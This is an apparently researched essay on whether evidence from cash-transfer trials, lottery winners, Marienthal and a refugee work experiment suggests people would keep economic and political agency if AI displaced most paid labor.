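# What Evidence on Unearned Income Predicts About Human Agency After AI Displaces Labor

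## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Unearned income is money that a person or a state receives without working for it or taxing work. Examples include lottery prizes, cash grants from charities, dividends, and government oil revenue. Economists and political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly to answer questions unrelated to artificial intelligence, such as whether welfare payments discourage work or why so many oil-rich states are autocracies. Their research is also relevant to AI. If machines come to do most paid work, most people will have to live on something other than wages, and it is an open question how much say they would keep over their own lives, their governments, and the AI systems that produce the income.

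*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work, at around 60% for over a century. No large modern economy has run without wages, so the evidence has to come from people and states that already live on unearned income for other reasons. Each of these cases only partly resembles an economy in which AI has displaced labor.

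### The argument that the public loses its leverage

The worry runs in four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, and employers stop hiring people.
2. Income reaches the public by other routes, such as a government transfer or a share in a public fund.
3. Governments now collect their revenue from AI companies and the owners of machines, and employers no longer have staff who might quit or strike. Those in power need neither the public's taxes nor its work.
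4. Ignoring the public has become cheap, and over time those in power do ignore it.

In this scenario, people lose political leverage, the ability to make those in power respond because ignoring them has consequences. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. Without that need, he writes, the "implicit social contract of democracy may stop working".

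Whether wages would really fade depends on how AI and human work combine. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write the thinking that goes into production as

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

where $H$ is human cognitive work, $AI$ is the machine kind, $\beta$ is a weight, and $\omega$ measures how easily one replaces the other. If $\omega$ is negative, AI stays a tool and the work still needs people. Human work is then the bottleneck, bottlenecks earn money, and labor keeps a stable share of income however good the tools get. If $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task alone. Labor's share then contains the factor $(H/S)^{\omega}$, which shrinks towards zero as AI grows faster than human work. The income goes to whoever owns the computers and robots.

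Those owners are few, whereas human work is spread widely because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, "everyone has exactly one brain". They put the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock.

The argument from money to power needs a further claim, which Kulveit and colleagues develop most fully. They argue that people steer governments and markets explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because governments and markets cannot function without human labor and thought. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would, in their view, have little incentive to secure its citizens' representation. (Other writers call this incentive problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the hypothesis that resource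 wealth worsens government or growth.) The Oxford economist Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), thinks that once elites no longer depend on workers, they have no reason to support a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to every individual. The replacement income might then never arrive. He offers this as a tail risk, not a forecast.

The argument's weak point is its last step. Governments also answer to voters, courts and protesters, and a government that can lose an election has a reason to listen to people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. The argument holds only if votes stop influencing governments once the economic leverage behind them is gone. That may be true, but Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that nobody has ever observed a case where that leverage was absent.

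### The argument that people gain

The rival hypothesis is that jobs limit people's freedom, and that a secure, unconditional income would let them take a larger part in public life. Someone who must work fifty hours a week to pay the rent has little time for a council meeting and good reason not to annoy the boss. On this view, a secure income would give that person time, protection against risk, and independence from any one employer. The idea is at least as old as property qualifications for voting, whose defenders claimed that a man who relied on another for his living could not vote freely. The same premise can support the opposite policy of giving everybody a living.

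Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, which advocates UBI, makes a modern case of this kind based on security, individual freedom and a fairer share of jointly created wealth. Mureithi also warns that powerful companies might use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance while ownership stays concentrated. Even Carvalho accepts that AI could bring "unprecedented human freedom". But a person who lives on a government payment relies on the government, which is awkward for the old premise.

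Some people see alternatives to these two futures. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. He favors this partly because tight job markets give workers the power to turn offers down.

The optimistic hypothesis is mostly about what money does to the people who receive it, while the pessimistic one is mostly about what happens to a government or a company that no longer depends on those people. Both could be true, although debates about UBI often treat them as opposites. A monthly payment could make each recipient calmer, freer and more politically active during the same years in which the government loses its reason to listen to them.

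### Three levels of agency

Agency here means the ability to choose and get results. A person can have it over their own life, as a citizen among other citizens, and jointly with others over institutions and AI systems.

A hypothetical woman of forty receives a generous monthly income from a fund that three AI companies finance. She chose her town, is learning the cello, and sees her children every afternoon. She has more control over her own life than most people alive today. She also votes, but every party depends on the same three companies for the state's revenue, so none offers to change the terms of the fund or the uses of the AI systems behind it. She and her neighbors can't strike or dispute their taxes, because they have no jobs and pay no tax. A survey of life satisfaction would record her as a success and would not measure her lack of political influence.

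Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a similar case, in which people stay well off in absolute terms while their influence over the economy declines. Positive findings about recipients' wellbeing, of which there are a fair number, therefore cannot settle the political question.

### Where displacement stands in late 2026

AI has not come close to making human work unnecessary. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add over 90,000, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026).

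Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll firm ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

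It is unclear how much of this AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. Other evidence suggests that AI contributed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

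French data look similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. *IA générative*, an article in the trade publication Le Monde Informatique, puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Yet terminations fell too, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total headcount as other firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) still regards the net effect on jobs as uncertain, since AI can replace some workers while raising demand for others. It also cites the short time span of the data and the modest number of firms that have adopted AI.

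Irwin and Brown describe a larger estimate, from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Even if AI explained all of it, this would mean that certain careers had become harder to enter, while nearly everyone still lived on their own wages or someone else's.

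### Kinds of unearned income

No population yet lives on AI-funded payments, so researchers have to reason from existing forms of unearned income, which differ widely. Four features seem likely to matter for agency: whether a person or a state receives the money, who controls its source, whether anyone can take it away, and whether the recipient still works.

| Income | Who receives it | Who controls the source | Who can withdraw it | Does the recipient still work? |
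|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery prize | A person | The winner, once the lottery has paid out | Nobody | Usually |
| Charity transfer | A person or household | The charity and its donors | The charity, when the program ends or sooner | Usually |
| State dividend | Each eligible resident | The government | The legislature, by changing the law | Usually |
| Pension | A person | A government or a pension fund | The legislature, for public pensions, against stiff resistance | Mostly not |
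| Oil revenue | A state | The government, subject to world prices | No resident; low prices or empty wells can end it | Residents may, but the state has less need to tax their pay |

An AI dividend would match none of these rows. Its recipients would have stopped working, as pensioners have. The government could cut it, as it can a state dividend, and the treasury paying it might resemble an oil exporter's. Pensions come closest to showing daily life without a job, but pensioners generally feel that they earned the money over a working life, and current workers often fund it. Someone who never had a job could not claim to have earned the dividend that way.

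A lottery prize differs from the other kinds of unearned income because nobody can threaten to withhold the money once the winner has it. Studies of winners are therefore useful for learning how wealth affects people, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of dependence.

### What random assignment isolates

Richer people differ from poorer people in many outcomes, voting among them. Such an income gradient proves little about money, because richer people also tend to have more schooling and better-connected parents. Write $D=1$ for people who have the extra income and $D=0$ for those who do not. Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome a person would have with the money and $Y(0)$ the outcome the same person would have without it. Only one of the two ever happens. A simple comparison of the groups then gives

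$$E[Y(1)\mid D=1] - E[Y(0)\mid D=0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect of the money}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{difference that was there anyway}}$$

If a coin toss decides who gets the money, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so the unwanted second term is zero apart from chance. A large sample keeps chance differences small.

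OpenResearch, a US research organization, ran a trial on this principle. It gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked roughly 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than a control group, according to figures Mureithi cites. Because assignment was random, researchers can attribute that difference to the cash. AI was not assigned to occupations at random, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues have to address alternative explanations one by one.

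Lotteries also assign money at random, though not for research, and the sums are much larger. Among people who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, chance alone determines who wins, so researchers can compare winners with those other players, or big winners with small ones. Lottery players are not, however, a random sample of the public.

### From a few recipients to a whole economy

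A trial measures the effect of paying one person while the rest of the world stays put. Let $Y_i(d,p,w)$ be person $i$'s outcome, where $d$ records whether that person gets the payment, $p$ is the share of the population that gets it, and $w$ is the wage on offer. With today's wage written as $w_0$, a small trial estimates the average of

$$Y_i(1,0,w_0) - Y_i(0,0,w_0)$$

while a question about life after displacement concerns something closer to

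$$Y_i(1,1,0) - Y_i(0,0,w_0).$$

Three things change at once in the second expression, and the trial varied one of them. If every tenant in a city has another $1,000 a month, landlords can raise rents and take part of the gain. A person who cuts back on work while the neighbors keep their jobs may feel idle, but might not if the neighbors were home too, though they might also all be worse off together. The OpenResearch recipients could keep their jobs, and their payments had an end date, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with employers. Growiec and colleagues note that the trials found limited effects on work but that no country has a permanent UBI. These differences do not all bias the results in the same direction, so one cannot correct for them by discounting the trial results by some factor.

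The most serious gap concerns power, because cash trials cannot show the loss of leverage that Amodei and Carvalho fear, however large the sample. During a trial, the government still needs taxes on the recipients' pay and on everyone else's, and employers still need staff. To look for that loss of leverage, researchers have to compare whole states, or the same state before and after its revenue changed. Oil fields are not randomly assigned, so researchers rely on the timing of discoveries and on swings in world oil prices. The evidence about recipients is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the governments that would be paying them.

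## How unearned income affects wellbeing and control over one's life

The hopeful view of unearned income is that a regular payment makes people financially secure enough to make choices they could not risk before, and that those choices leave them happier and more in control of their lives. Two randomized trials, one in Germany and one in the US, tested this with similar monthly payments over three years. German recipients reported large gains that outlasted the payments, while American recipients felt better for about a year and then no better than the control group.

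### The German trial

Mein Grundeinkommen, a German charity that supports basic income, paid for the trial out of private donations. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) compares 107 people who received 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, with 1,580 people who received only small fees for answering surveys. (According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* page, 122 people received money in all, but the research papers cover 107 of them.) Recipients had to complete a survey every six months but could otherwise do as they liked.

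More than two million people had signed up. The researchers considered only those who were 21 to 40, lived alone, and had a net income between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month, and they excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefits. They then grouped people into blocks of 32 with similar income, health, politics and other traits, and randomly picked two recipients from each block (three from one block). They used blocks because, with so few recipients, a simple random draw could easily have produced unbalanced groups. The payments raised household income by 46% to 110%.

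Bohmann and colleagues express their results in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that makes it possible to compare effects measured on different scales:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\left(\bar Y^{\text{paid}}_{\text{later}}-\bar Y^{\text{paid}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(\bar Y^{\text{control}}_{\text{later}}-\bar Y^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)}{SD_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is a group's average score. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

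Over the three years, life satisfaction rose the most, by 0.426 SD. Mental health improved by 0.306 SD and sense of purpose in life by 0.250 SD. The mental health score combines a standard depression screener with questions about stress, and both improved. Recipients quickly got used to the income. The effect on their satisfaction with it fell from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end, while the broader gains stayed roughly level.

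The gains in wellbeing also outlasted the payments. A combined index of mental health and wellbeing was 0.379 SD higher during the program, 0.331 SD higher six months after the last payment and 0.362 SD higher after eighteen months, so on average 91% of the effect remained. (WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a university news article on the trial, puts it at around 80%.) Bohmann and colleagues think the effect lasted because recipients had formed better habits, such as sleeping more, that they could keep up without the payments. But recipients also saved about 455 euros a month more than the control group, or roughly 16,400 euros over three years, so many of them probably still had some of that money when they answered the last survey.

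### From security to choices

Savings are the clearest sign that the money made recipients more secure. They saved more than a third of it, and by the end the share of recipients with assets below 10,000 euros was 14 percentage points lower than it would have been without the money. They gave away another 7% to 8%, mostly to family and friends, and spent about 225 euros a month more than the control group on travel and leisure.

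The money changed how recipients spent their time only modestly. They spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, on top of about 8.5 hours. They also slept 1.2 or 2.5 hours a week longer, depending on whether the estimate adjusts for how much they slept before, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. The time they spent on sport, education, chores, entertainment and volunteering showed no clear change.

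Bohmann and colleagues also asked participants how autonomous they felt in their own lives, and recipients scored 0.32 SD higher than the control group. This is the trial's most direct evidence about agency, but it comes from one survey question that the researchers did not ask before the payments began, so they could not subtract any earlier difference between the groups. When recipients described the effects of the money in their own words, 72% mentioned financial security and 25% mentioned greater freedom of choice.

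*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records and surveys and found no effect on moves between jobs. This surprised the researchers, since people with more freedom might be expected to leave bad jobs more often. Employment did not change detectably either, though recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and a few more of them enrolled in training or education. Yet their satisfaction with work rose by about 0.24 SD in the second half of the program. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the trial, told WU Vienna that merely having the option to leave "changes how people experience their work". Many recipients reported that a financial safety net had improved their bargaining position. This explanation implies that people can gain control over their lives in ways that employment records don't show, which is plausible but hard to check.

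All of the wellbeing results are self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure the stress hormone cortisol in hair, but too few participants sent samples. About half of the recipients supported basic income at the start, so they might have exaggerated their happiness to help the cause. Two findings give some reason to doubt this. Recipients ended up no keener on basic income than the control group, and their reports of how much they worked matched official records, even though overstating their work would have helped rebut the critics' main charge, that basic income makes people lazy.

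Disappointment in the control group may have inflated some effects more than others. The control group's mental health barely changed, so the effect on mental health came almost entirely from improvement among recipients. But the control group's sense of purpose fell by 0.134 SD, which accounts for over half of the apparent gain in purpose. Bohmann and colleagues argue that disappointment at losing the draw would have lowered every outcome, not just a few. Still, the effect on purpose is the least secure of the three main findings, and it is only weakly significant without adjustment for the groups' starting levels.

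### The American trial

OpenResearch's trial, in which 1,000 people received $1,000 a month, was nearly ten times as large and reached poorer people. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped fund it after arguing that automation might create a need for a basic income (Corinth and Mayhew, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, 2026). In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that participants were 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, in households with incomes of up to three times the federal poverty level. Average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the payments added about 40%. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month, which probably helped keep them answering surveys, and 96% of all participants took part in the final survey.

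Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be employed than the control group, and they worked about 1.4 hours a week less. Their partners cut back on work by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients used the free time mainly for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. People who changed jobs did not end up in better ones. The researchers asked about pay, schedules and treatment by the boss, among other things, and could rule out an improvement in overall job quality of more than 0.022 standard deviations.

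Some choices changed modestly. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points more likely to move to a new home. They took more interest in starting a business but did not start noticeably more businesses. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes toward work report that recipients came to see work as more important, even as they did slightly less of it. Their political participation stayed the same. OpenResearch describes recipients as having more agency to form goals and act on them, and notes that they were 5% more likely to have a budget.

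The effects on wellbeing did not last. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) found that stress fell by almost 0.1 SD in the first year and that recipients had less trouble affording food. By the second year, stress was back at the control group's level. The gains in food security and life satisfaction also faded. Averaging over the whole program, with more weight on later years, Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement in mental health larger than 0.028 SD.

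The two groups of recipients differed most in how much of the money they kept. American recipients spent nearly all of it and finished with an estimated net debt about $1,000 higher than the control group's. They paid more in rent and had larger monthly debt payments, which Miller and colleagues suggest may have been hard to keep up as the program neared its end. The US payments therefore seem to have made life easier for a while without making people secure. OpenResearch itself says that cash alone cannot solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing.

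### Why the results differ

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 107 and 1,580 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Monthly payment | €1,200; controls nothing | $1,000; controls $50 |
| People per household at the start | 1 | 3.0 on average |
| In paid work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Saving | About €455 a month more than controls | No gain in net worth |
| Employment | No detectable change | 3.9 points lower |
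| Weekly hours of work | About 1.3 fewer | About 1.4 fewer |
| Mental health during the program | 0.306 SD better | Gain of at most 0.028 SD |

Bohmann and colleagues put most weight on household size. An American payment had to support three people on average, so each person's share was far smaller than a German recipient's. The American recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or about $317 per household member. Treating a dollar as a euro, that is 26% of the German payment. If the effect on mental health were proportional to money per person, the US trial should have found a gain of about 0.08 SD, or about 0.04 SD using the low end of the German trial's margin of error. Miller and colleagues could rule out gains as small as 0.028 SD, so household size can explain much of the gap but not all of it, unless payments have to pass some threshold before they help.

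A related explanation is that control over the money matters more than the amount. Someone who lives alone can spend 1,200 euros on a trip or a course without asking anybody, while a parent has to weigh that spending against the children's needs. Bohmann and colleagues point to a trial in Uganda, where cash did not improve the mental health of adolescent girls who had to spend it on family needs. But neither the German nor the US trial randomly assigned control of the money within households, so the effect of individual control can't be separated from the other differences between single Germans and American families. By the end of the German program, about a third of participants lived with someone, yet the average gains had not shrunk.

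Germany's wider safety net may have helped too. German recipients already had health insurance and fairly strong protections at work, so they could use the extra money for savings, travel and friends. In the US sample, 29% started without health insurance and 27% had skipped medical care because of the cost. The safety-net explanation fits the difference in savings well, but it fits less well with evidence from poorer countries, where public support is usually thinner and recipients of cash transfers still benefit. Their mental health improves by 0.07 SD on average, according to a review that Bohmann and colleagues cite. A thin safety net therefore does not always cancel the benefit, and the German effect, at over four times that average, looks unusually large.

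Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that American recipients lost some of the benefit by working less, since jobs give people structure and company as well as pay. This explanation is weak. Hours fell by nearly the same amount in both countries. The German trial's margin of error for employment is about five percentage points either way, so its data are compatible with the 3.9-point fall seen in the US. Even if the mental health of every American who stopped working because of the payments had fallen by one standard deviation, the average would have dropped by only 0.039 SD.

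The trials recruited very different people. The Germans had answered a public call for a basic income experiment, nearly all of them had jobs, and their average wealth was about 25,000 euros. Most of the Americans had responded to a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, and their households typically had little or no wealth apart from property. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each sample but doesn't make the samples alike. The Germans may have already had plans and lacked only the money to carry them out. If so, their results are a good guide to how a secure income affects people who are already fairly well placed, but not to how it would affect everybody.

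This selection matters for AI because the people it displaces will not all resemble the German volunteers. Some will have savings and ideas for how to use their time, while others will have overdue rent and dependants to support. The same monthly payment could give the first group more freedom, while the second might have to spend most of it on rent and debt.

### How much small trials can tell

Chance alone does not explain the German result. The margin of error around the mental health effect runs from about 0.16 to 0.45 SD, well above any effect consistent with the US data. Two million people had heard of the trial before the first payment went out, so it did not get noticed because of its striking results. But small trials of cash payments generally have a poor record, as Corinth and Mayhew show for employment.

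Two economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, counted 122 US pilot programs that paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 assigned the money at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments in those 30 raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points, so the other 26 must have averaged an increase of about 1.4 points.

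Much of the variation among the small pilots is noise. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. With that many recipients, 175 controls and about 53% of people in work, the margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.53\times0.47}{151}+\frac{0.53\times0.47}{175}}\approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points either way. Such a pilot could not detect a fall of three points. The published estimates accordingly range from a drop of 19 points to a rise of 20. People also left the pilots in large numbers, 37% of participants on average and 55% in the Los Angeles pilot, which was the largest. If those who did well were more likely to keep answering, or less likely, the results would be biased in a way that no sample size can fix. The four larger pilots deserve more trust on the whole, though Los Angeles is one of them.

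*Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) reports lower mental distress among 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years. But Bohmann and colleagues count Stockton among the trials in rich countries that found no lasting improvement in mental health. Judging only by the number and quality of trials, a typical program in a rich country would probably do less for mental health than the German one did. The OpenResearch trial is the best single piece of evidence about low-income households, and the German trial shows that a much better outcome is possible for some people.

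### Lottery winners

Cash trials end after a few years, and recipients know it. Lottery winners keep their money, so they provide a better test of lasting wealth. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) studied Swedes who had won large prizes. According to Bohmann and colleagues, the study found that each $100,000 raised long-term life satisfaction by just 0.034 standard deviations and that the winnings did not improve mental health.

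That effect is much smaller per unit of money than the one in the German trial, where 43,200 euros in total raised general life satisfaction by 0.351 SD, more than twenty times as much for the same amount. But winners have to spread a prize over the rest of their lives. Over thirty years, ignoring interest, $100,000 comes to about $278 a month. Scaled up to 1,200 a month, the Swedish effect would be roughly 0.15 SD, which makes the German effect a little over twice as large. Bohmann and colleagues argue that monthly payments do more good than lump sums because each payment reminds people that they are secure, and because people don't have to manage the money. The German estimate may also be too high, or winners may have had longer to get used to being richer.

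Some other lottery studies find improvements in mental health, and one finds possible harm. Overall, the lottery studies suggest that lasting wealth makes people somewhat more satisfied with their lives but does not greatly change how they feel from day to day. American recipients, by contrast, did not report greater life satisfaction in their third year.

Most lottery winners do not stop working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) found that Swedish winners reduced their earnings immediately and permanently, but modestly. In the paper's model, winners earn 11 cents less over a lifetime for each dollar won. The response was similar across age, sex and education. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' income from other sources fell by about 16 cents for each dollar they received. Recipients evidently treat unearned income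 mostly as an addition to their wages, even when nobody can take it away.

### Money on top of a job

This is the main obstacle to applying any of these results to a world in which AI does most paid work. Let $V(m,j)$ be a person's wellbeing with monthly income $m$, where $j$ is 1 if the person has a job and 0 if not. For someone who earns a wage $w$ and keeps the job, a payment of $b$ has the effect

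$$V(w+b,1)-V(w,1).$$

Someone who loses the job and lives on the payment instead experiences

$$V(b,0)-V(w,1)=\underbrace{V(b,1)-V(w,1)}_{\text{change in income}}+\underbrace{V(b,0)-V(b,1)}_{\text{loss of the job}}.$$

If the payment replaces the whole wage, so that $b=w$, the first term is zero. The person is no richer than before, so they do not get the benefits that German recipients got from having more money. The only remaining effect is that of losing the job, which the cash trials were not designed to measure. If the payment is smaller than the old wage, as $1,000 a month would be for most workers, the person is also poorer.

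Many people in the US trial had no job when it began, but they could still look for one. Recipients were more likely than the control group to search for work, particularly toward the end. The German recipients nearly all had jobs and mostly kept them. Fiedler's statement that being able to leave a job changes how people feel about it describes people who had a job to leave and an employer who preferred that they stay.

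## What people lose when they lose work but not income

Someone who loses a job and keeps the same income may still lose a good deal. Marie Jahoda, an Austrian social psychologist, proposed the best-known account of what that is. She called pay the manifest function of a job, because everyone intends it. Jobs also have five latent functions, effects that nobody designed them to have but that people need for their mental health. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe them as follows:

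- **Time structure:** A job gives shape to the day, the week and the year. People follow timetables from early childhood, and Jahoda thought that most of them cannot easily replace one that disappears.
- **Social contact:** Work brings people together regularly with others outside their family.
- **Collective purpose:** Workers feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- **Status:** Almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does.
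- **Activity:** Jobs set goals that push people to do things. Jahoda believed that without such goals people tend to be idle, and that idleness makes them unhappy.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies and volunteering supply some of these things, but thought they rarely supply enough. If she was right, a guaranteed income would repair only part of the damage from job loss.

Her theory is about mental health, which is not the same as agency. But someone who can't organize a day will struggle to carry out plans, and people who rarely meet will find it hard to act together. (Some political scientists add that jobs teach skills people use in politics, such as running a meeting.)

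### The unemployed of Marienthal

Jahoda developed the theory from a study she worked on in the early 1930s in Marienthal, a village of textile workers near Vienna. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes the village before the Depression as a Social Democratic stronghold with a workers' library, clubs, and left-wing newspapers that people read eagerly. The village's only factory closed in 1930. According to Marcus, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle a debate about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

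The researchers got to know the villagers by handing out clothes, teaching sewing and running free clinics. Beaumont reports that 367 of the village's 478 families lived entirely on unemployment benefits, and a growing number had used up their entitlement.

They found that people had become apathetic and did less even though they had far more free time. Lazarsfeld, one of the study's leaders, wrote that villagers stopped reading newspapers even when they got them for free, and left political organizations even when membership cost nothing. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60% between 1929 and 1931, although the unemployed could buy it at a reduced price. McMurry quotes a local political leader who had once read every issue closely: "Now I just look at a little of it and throw it away." Children's wishes were also more modest, costing 1.50 schillings on average,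 compared with 4 schillings for children elsewhere.

A 1938 review of over 100 studies also concluded that unemployment led to apathy more than to radical politics, according to Kasy and Lehner's *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

Marienthal is a poor guide to what happens when people lose work but not income, because the villagers lost both at once. The free newspapers show that price wasn't the only reason people stopped reading, but families worried about food may have had little interest in party news. The researchers also had no similar village with a working factory for comparison. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2021) argues that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its origins in Austrian Marxism. The researchers were looking for either apathy or revolt, so they may have paid less attention to villagers who showed neither.

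### How much of the harm comes from lost income

To test the theory, Paul and colleagues combined 106 later studies, most of them from Australia, North America and western Europe. Employed people reported more of all five latent functions than unemployed people, and each function predicted mental health even after the researchers accounted for the other four and for money. The five functions and people's financial situation together explained 19% of the variation in mental health.

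These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the harm a replacement income could undo. Let $d_k$ be the gap between employed and unemployed people on function $k$, in standard deviations, and let $\beta_k$ be the strength of its link to mental health when the others are held constant. The predicted gap in mental health is then

$$\sum_k \beta_k d_k .$$

| | Gap, $d_k$ | Link to mental health, $\beta_k$ | Contribution |
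|---|---|---|---|
| Financial situation | 0.73 | 0.195 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.126 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.160 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.01 |

Money accounts for about 31% of the harm of unemployment, status for 26%, and the other four functions of work for 43%. Taken literally, these figures imply that fully replacing an unemployed person's income would remove less than a third of the harm.

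The estimate should not be taken literally, because the gaps and the links come from different sets of studies and all of them are correlations. Depression can make a day feel empty and pointless, and it can also lead to job loss. If it does both, the table exaggerates what work contributes. The table does show that money matters more than Jahoda thought. She expected modern welfare states to make the financial side of unemployment fairly unimportant, but Paul and colleagues found that it mattered as much as the strongest latent functions.

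### An experiment that separated work from pay

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested what work does apart from income by giving two groups the same money and requiring only one to work for it. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar about two years earlier.

They randomly assigned small neighborhoods of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka for the same survey. The work group also received 450 taka on average, but they earned it, at 150 taka a day for about three days a week. Their job was to walk around four times a day and record what fifteen neighbors were doing by marking a sheet of pictures, which took about two and a half hours a day. The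 refugees were told that aid groups would use the data to improve services.

Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures into an index of psychosocial wellbeing. Work raised the index by 0.21, while cash raised it by 0.06, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group and by 0.01 in the cash group. The exception was life satisfaction, which rose by 0.29 with work and 0.23 with cash alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

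One of the seven measures, how much control people said they had over events in their lives, bears directly on agency. Work raised it by 0.23 standard deviations and cash by only 0.04. Recipients in the German cash trial did feel more autonomous, but nearly all of them already had jobs.

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. According to the abstract, 66% of the employed would give up cash payments to work temporarily for free. The detailed results in the working paper are slightly different. About 70% would work for nothing, and 55% would do so even if it meant turning down 200 taka for answering a brief survey, which was about as much as the average refugee had in savings. These were real offers, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

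### Men, women and the reasons work helped

The benefit of work over cash was larger among men:

| Effect, in standard deviations | Men, work | Men, cash | Women, work | Women, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosocial index | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Improvement in depression | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Sense of one's value to the family | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Women's power in the household | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

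The last row combines beliefs about who should make household decisions with attitudes toward violence by a partner. Women's views shifted by about the same amount whether or not they had worked for the money, so cash alone seems to have given them a stronger sense of their rights at home. Men may have felt that a handout made them less valuable as breadwinners. But the sample had only 223 women, and those who were married all had their husbands' permission. The differences between the sexes are also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

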